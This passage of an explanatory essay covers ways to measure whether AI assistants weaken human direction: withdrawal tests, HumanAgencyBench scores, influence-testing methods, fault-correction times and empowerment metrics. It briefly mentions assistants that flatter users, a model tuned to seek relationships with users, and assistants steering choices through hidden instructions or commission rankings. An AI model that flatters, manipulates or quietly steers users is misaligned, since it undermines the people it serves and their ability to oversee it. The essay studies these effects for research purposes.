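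Withdrawal tests, which take the assistant away, should measure what people can do without it and, separately, what they choose to do once they have it back. Researchers have mostly measured performance, as Liu and colleagues did. UT Austin reports, for example, that the engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of the library, but that score doesn't show what they would have delegated the following month.

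For the purchasing manager, a good test would first measure how well she judges suppliers without the assistant. Her employer would then randomly assign some buyers to work without it for several weeks, test everybody again and return the assistant. If she then compares more suppliers herself than before, she is taking back work she had delegated. If she has become worse at judging suppliers and delegates more than before, she is in the loop that worries people, where delegating weakens skill and weaker skill leads to more delegating. Such a test would be expensive because some people use assistants a great deal. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

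Outages provide a similar test with less effort, since they cut off heavy and light users alike and nobody chooses to take part. But waiting out a two-hour outage is sensible, so it is weak evidence about dependence. A week-long outage would reveal more, including whether people switched to a rival assistant and stayed with it.

People may hurry back to an assistant without valuing it. In a month-long trial with 3,500 people, the UK AI Security Institute adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Gausen explains in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at first but brought no lasting benefit. A withdrawal test should therefore measure how satisfied people are as well as whether they come back.

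### Changes across professions and institutions

Assistants might make people's choices more alike even if no individual could tell. To measure this, researchers record what many people choose before and after they adopt an assistant or its maker changes the model, and compare any shift with that among people who didn't experience the change. Suppose the share of analysts using a certain method rises from 40% to 55% among users of an updated assistant, and from 40% to 45% among everyone else. The update probably accounts for about 10 points of the 15-point rise among users.

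*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studies one such change, the introduction of generative AI by the financial data service FactSet in 2023. Reports by analysts associated with FactSet then drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. These figures measure the variety within each report, which can rise even as analysts converge. If four analysts who had each used a different source now all use the same three, each report has three times as many sources, but the four analysts together use three sources instead of four.

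The same study illustrates why variety shouldn't be the only measure. The analysts' forecasts became relatively less accurate when they had more information to process, while a machine-learning model given the same inputs did not show this decline. The analysts seem to have had more information than they could absorb, in which case additional sources would not have made them better informed.

A study of quantitative social scientists may provide better evidence on convergence. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 of them in early 2026 as a baseline, and the study includes giving some of them, chosen at random, access to Claude Code. The study is mainly about productivity, but Anthropic has raised the possibility that AI's analytical choices could shape what society knows about itself. If the researchers' methods are on record, the experiment could show whether those with access come to analyse data in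 the same way. IT之家 reports that the Greenfields trial researchers warned of the false consensus that could result if many teams used one model with the same default. Telling false consensus from real progress also requires checking whether the shared answer is right.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for companies and governments, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, which may show how far lawmaking has outgrown what people can follow. No statistical agency collects the first two. Researchers can measure the length of laws and count their cross-references, but the results are hard to interpret because tax codes were already confusing long before ChatGPT, and assistants may help citizens understand complex laws.

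The indicator for company decisions depends on what counts as a decision by AI. Suppose a board's directors sign 100 major decisions in a year, and an assistant recommends the chosen option in 80 of them. AI made none of these decisions if we count by signature, and 80 if we count by recommendation. The most informative figure is the number of decisions the directors would have made differently if the assistant had recommended another option. That might be 20, but only an experiment could reveal it.

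Measuring unsupervised spending has a similar weakness. If an owner approves each of her agent's purchases with a fingerprint but never looks at the alternatives, her unsupervised spending counts as zero.

Some older statistics are easier to use. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, while consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI replaced workers, labour's share would fall, and people would lose some of their economic influence. They could still grow richer for a long time, a combination Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, so rising incomes wouldn't refute their argument. A labour share that stayed near 60% while AI took over much of the work would be considerable evidence against it.

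### Testing the assistants

Studies of people are slow, and companies release new models every few weeks. Developers and outsiders therefore also test the models directly. The most relevant test for human direction is HumanAgencyBench, from Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and test six behaviours that should support it. These are the average scores of the 25 models they tested:

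| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for the crucial information a request leaves out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out the one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who wants the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
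| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

A language model wrote thousands of imaginary requests, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each reply out of 10, deducting points for every listed fault. In the learning test, for example, a reply loses 7 points for stating the final answer and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions.

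To check o3's marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with people's average score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a panel of people, but people disagree a good deal about what supports agency.

Scores varied widely between companies. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. Scores also changed sharply between versions, with Claude 3.5 models scoring around 90% on social boundaries and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. This suggests that support for users depends on developers' choices, as people who worry about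 corporate control would expect, though the developers may not have intended the result. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's may score quite differently.

A high score may not always be desirable. An experienced user may prefer a useful guess to a clarifying question, and an adult may want an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the test as a leaderboard or a score to maximise. All the requests are in English, and each gets a single reply, whereas reliance builds up over many conversations. A model could also score well on avoiding value manipulation by agreeing with whatever the user wants, which would count as sycophancy in another test.

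The main limitation is that no test of replies can show what they do to people. The UK AI Security Institute uses a wider range of methods, and Gausen, who works there, arranges them roughly by cost and complexity:

1. Refusal tests check whether a model declines to influence people in unacceptable ways.
2. Automated conversations pit the model against a simulated user over many turns.
3. In red teaming, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour.
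4. Monitoring of usage data looks for effects in real chats.
5. Randomised trials measure what happens to real people.

Refusal tests and automated conversations are the most common measurements because developers can repeat them with every new model. But influence also depends on who the user is, how long the exchange lasts and what the assistant is for. Tests with simulated users can't show whether an assistant changes a person's existing opinions or leads them to act, for example by quitting a job. The institute therefore regards randomised trials as the best method, and has run them with nearly 100,000 people. A sensible compromise would be to run the repeatable tests on every model and use occasional trials to check whether the scores predict effects on people.

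### How long faults last

The time between a fault's appearance and its correction measures whether human direction works in practice. The best record would separately list when the fault began, when somebody noticed it, when the company decided to act and when the last affected user had the repaired version. OpenAI recorded most of these times for the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users, but nobody keeps such a record for the whole industry.

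An average of correction times would understate how long faults last, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found. If five faults took four days each to fix and five others have gone unnoticed for a year, the published average is four days.

Auditors could estimate how many faults they have missed in an assistant by borrowing a method from ecology. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and a second team, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team has found two thirds of the faults on the second team's list. If it also found two thirds of all faults, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same faults, and both might overlook a slight bias toward one of two defensible options. A harder and more useful test would be to plant such a bias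 and measure how long auditors take to find it.

### How many outcomes a person can bring about

Some researchers hope to replace this collection of measures with a single quantity. In information theory, empowerment is the most information a person's actions can carry about later outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Sturgeon and colleagues mention it in connection with learning, which gives people more ways to shape their future. If A is the person's action and S is the state of the world afterwards, empowerment is:

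E = max I(A; S)

Here I(A; S) is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer learns about the action by seeing the outcome. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions.

When actions are reliable, empowerment can be measured by counting the outcomes a person can choose between. If the purchasing manager can reliably bring about any of four outcomes, such as an order from one of four firms, her empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions would identify which one she picked. It is 1 bit if she can bring about only two outcomes, and zero if the same thing happens whatever she does. Unreliable actions lower the figure, so an assistant that carried out the wrong one of two orders 10% of the time would reduce her empowerment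 from 1 bit to about 0.53.

This measure captures something important, because it falls when an assistant quietly removes options or ignores instructions. But it doesn't account for whose values guide the choice. Suppose two managers can each order from any of the four firms. One chooses by what she knows about late deliveries. The other always orders from the firm at the top of a list that her assistant's owner has sorted by commission. Both have 2 bits of empowerment, because the measure concerns what they could do, and the second manager could order from another firm even though she never does.

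In the Greenfields trial, the analysts were free to choose either option, yet a coin flip largely determined what they chose. Their freedom amounts to 1 bit of empowerment per choice. The same mathematics can measure the agent's influence. If the analysts followed the coin flip 86% of the time for both options, the coin carried about 0.42 bits of information about each choice.

Empowerment also ignores how much the options matter. A choice among four nearly identical hinges counts as 2 bits, while the choice between staying in a marriage and leaving it counts as 1. Power, a related measure that Sturgeon and colleagues also mention, is how well someone could achieve a range of different goals. It gives more weight to what outcomes are useful for, but it still doesn't show where the person's actual goal came from.

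### Reading the results together

Combinations of results are more informative:

| Combined results | What they support |
|---|---|
| High flip rate, fewer errors caught over time, weaker skills and more delegation after a break | Influence is accumulating in assistants |
| High flip rate on details, low flip rate on important choices | People remain in charge |
| High flip rate, better decisions by users' own standards, and users who still reject bad advice | People remain in charge and have a good adviser |
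| High flip rate and better decisions, but users who can't reject bad advice or work alone | Influence is accumulating, with benefits for now |
| High flip rate, leans that suit the owner, and slow correction of profitable faults | Control passes to those who tune assistants |
| Low flip rate, but AI settles more and more company decisions | People direct their own assistants while losing influence through institutions |
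| Choices converge, but the flip rate is low | None of the views by itself, since people may share good evidence or another influence |

A high flip rate needs the most careful interpretation when it comes with better decisions. Suppose managers write down their aims before seeing any advice, and independent judges decide which of two suppliers fits those aims better. Working alone, 70% of managers choose the better supplier. This rises to 90% when an assistant argues for that supplier and falls to 40% when it argues for the other, so the flip rate is 50 points.

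If the assistant favours the better supplier 95% of the time, 87.5% of managers choose well, far more than would do so alone. If an update lowers the assistant's rate to 60%, managers do no better than they would alone, and at 50% they do worse. The flip rate is 50 points in all three cases, because it measures how much managers' choices depend on which supplier the assistant favours, not whether that influence helps them. The managers are in charge if they would notice the update and start turning advice down, and a test with planted errors can show whether they would.

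The judges must use the managers' own written aims, because a decision can be free of errors and still serve something the managers don't care about.

### Who holds the data

No single organisation has all the information these tests require. AI companies hold the conversations, the memories, the history of each model and the rules for ranking products. Employers know what their staff decided and how those decisions turned out. Only users can say what they wanted, and some of them won't have worked it out until they are asked.

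The companies also have a conflict of interest. A finding that people can't do without an assistant would alarm regulators and attract investors, and a company can choose which studies to run and publish. Their research still has value. Anthropic paid for the Greenfields trial and publicised it in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), although many customers would find the result unsettling. But outsiders can't tell how many less interesting or more damaging studies a company has not published.

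Anthropic's pilot with three outside research groups is one example of researcher access. The groups chose their own questions, and the contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, confidential information, details that could help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers which ones and why. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections, and Anthropic is publishing the aggregate data. These are good terms, but a company could use its right to review accuracy to delay an unwelcome result if the two sides disagreed about what was accurate.

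The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, partly because every set of results had to pass a privacy review. Anthropic hasn't decided how far it can expand the programme. Researchers in the pilot also saw only totals, but the most important predictions are about how the same people change over time. Outside researchers would need a way to follow consenting users for months, a dated record of model and prompt changes, and a guarantee that they could publish. For assistants that earn commissions, they would also need to know what each seller pays. An independent body could hold the linked data and run approved analyses, so that neither the researchers nor the company's rivals saw any conversations.

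Researchers can start some of this work without the companies' permission. A university can write hidden instructions for a commercial model, randomly assign which option it favours, and repeat the Greenfields trial with nurses, teachers or purchasing managers. Because such trials deceive people about the assistant, researchers should use options that are equally good for the participants and tell them the truth afterwards, as the Cornell researchers did. Volunteers can also donate their chat histories. But only the company can test, or let others test, an agent that has managed somebody's errands for a year, with its memories and its owner's ranking rules intact.
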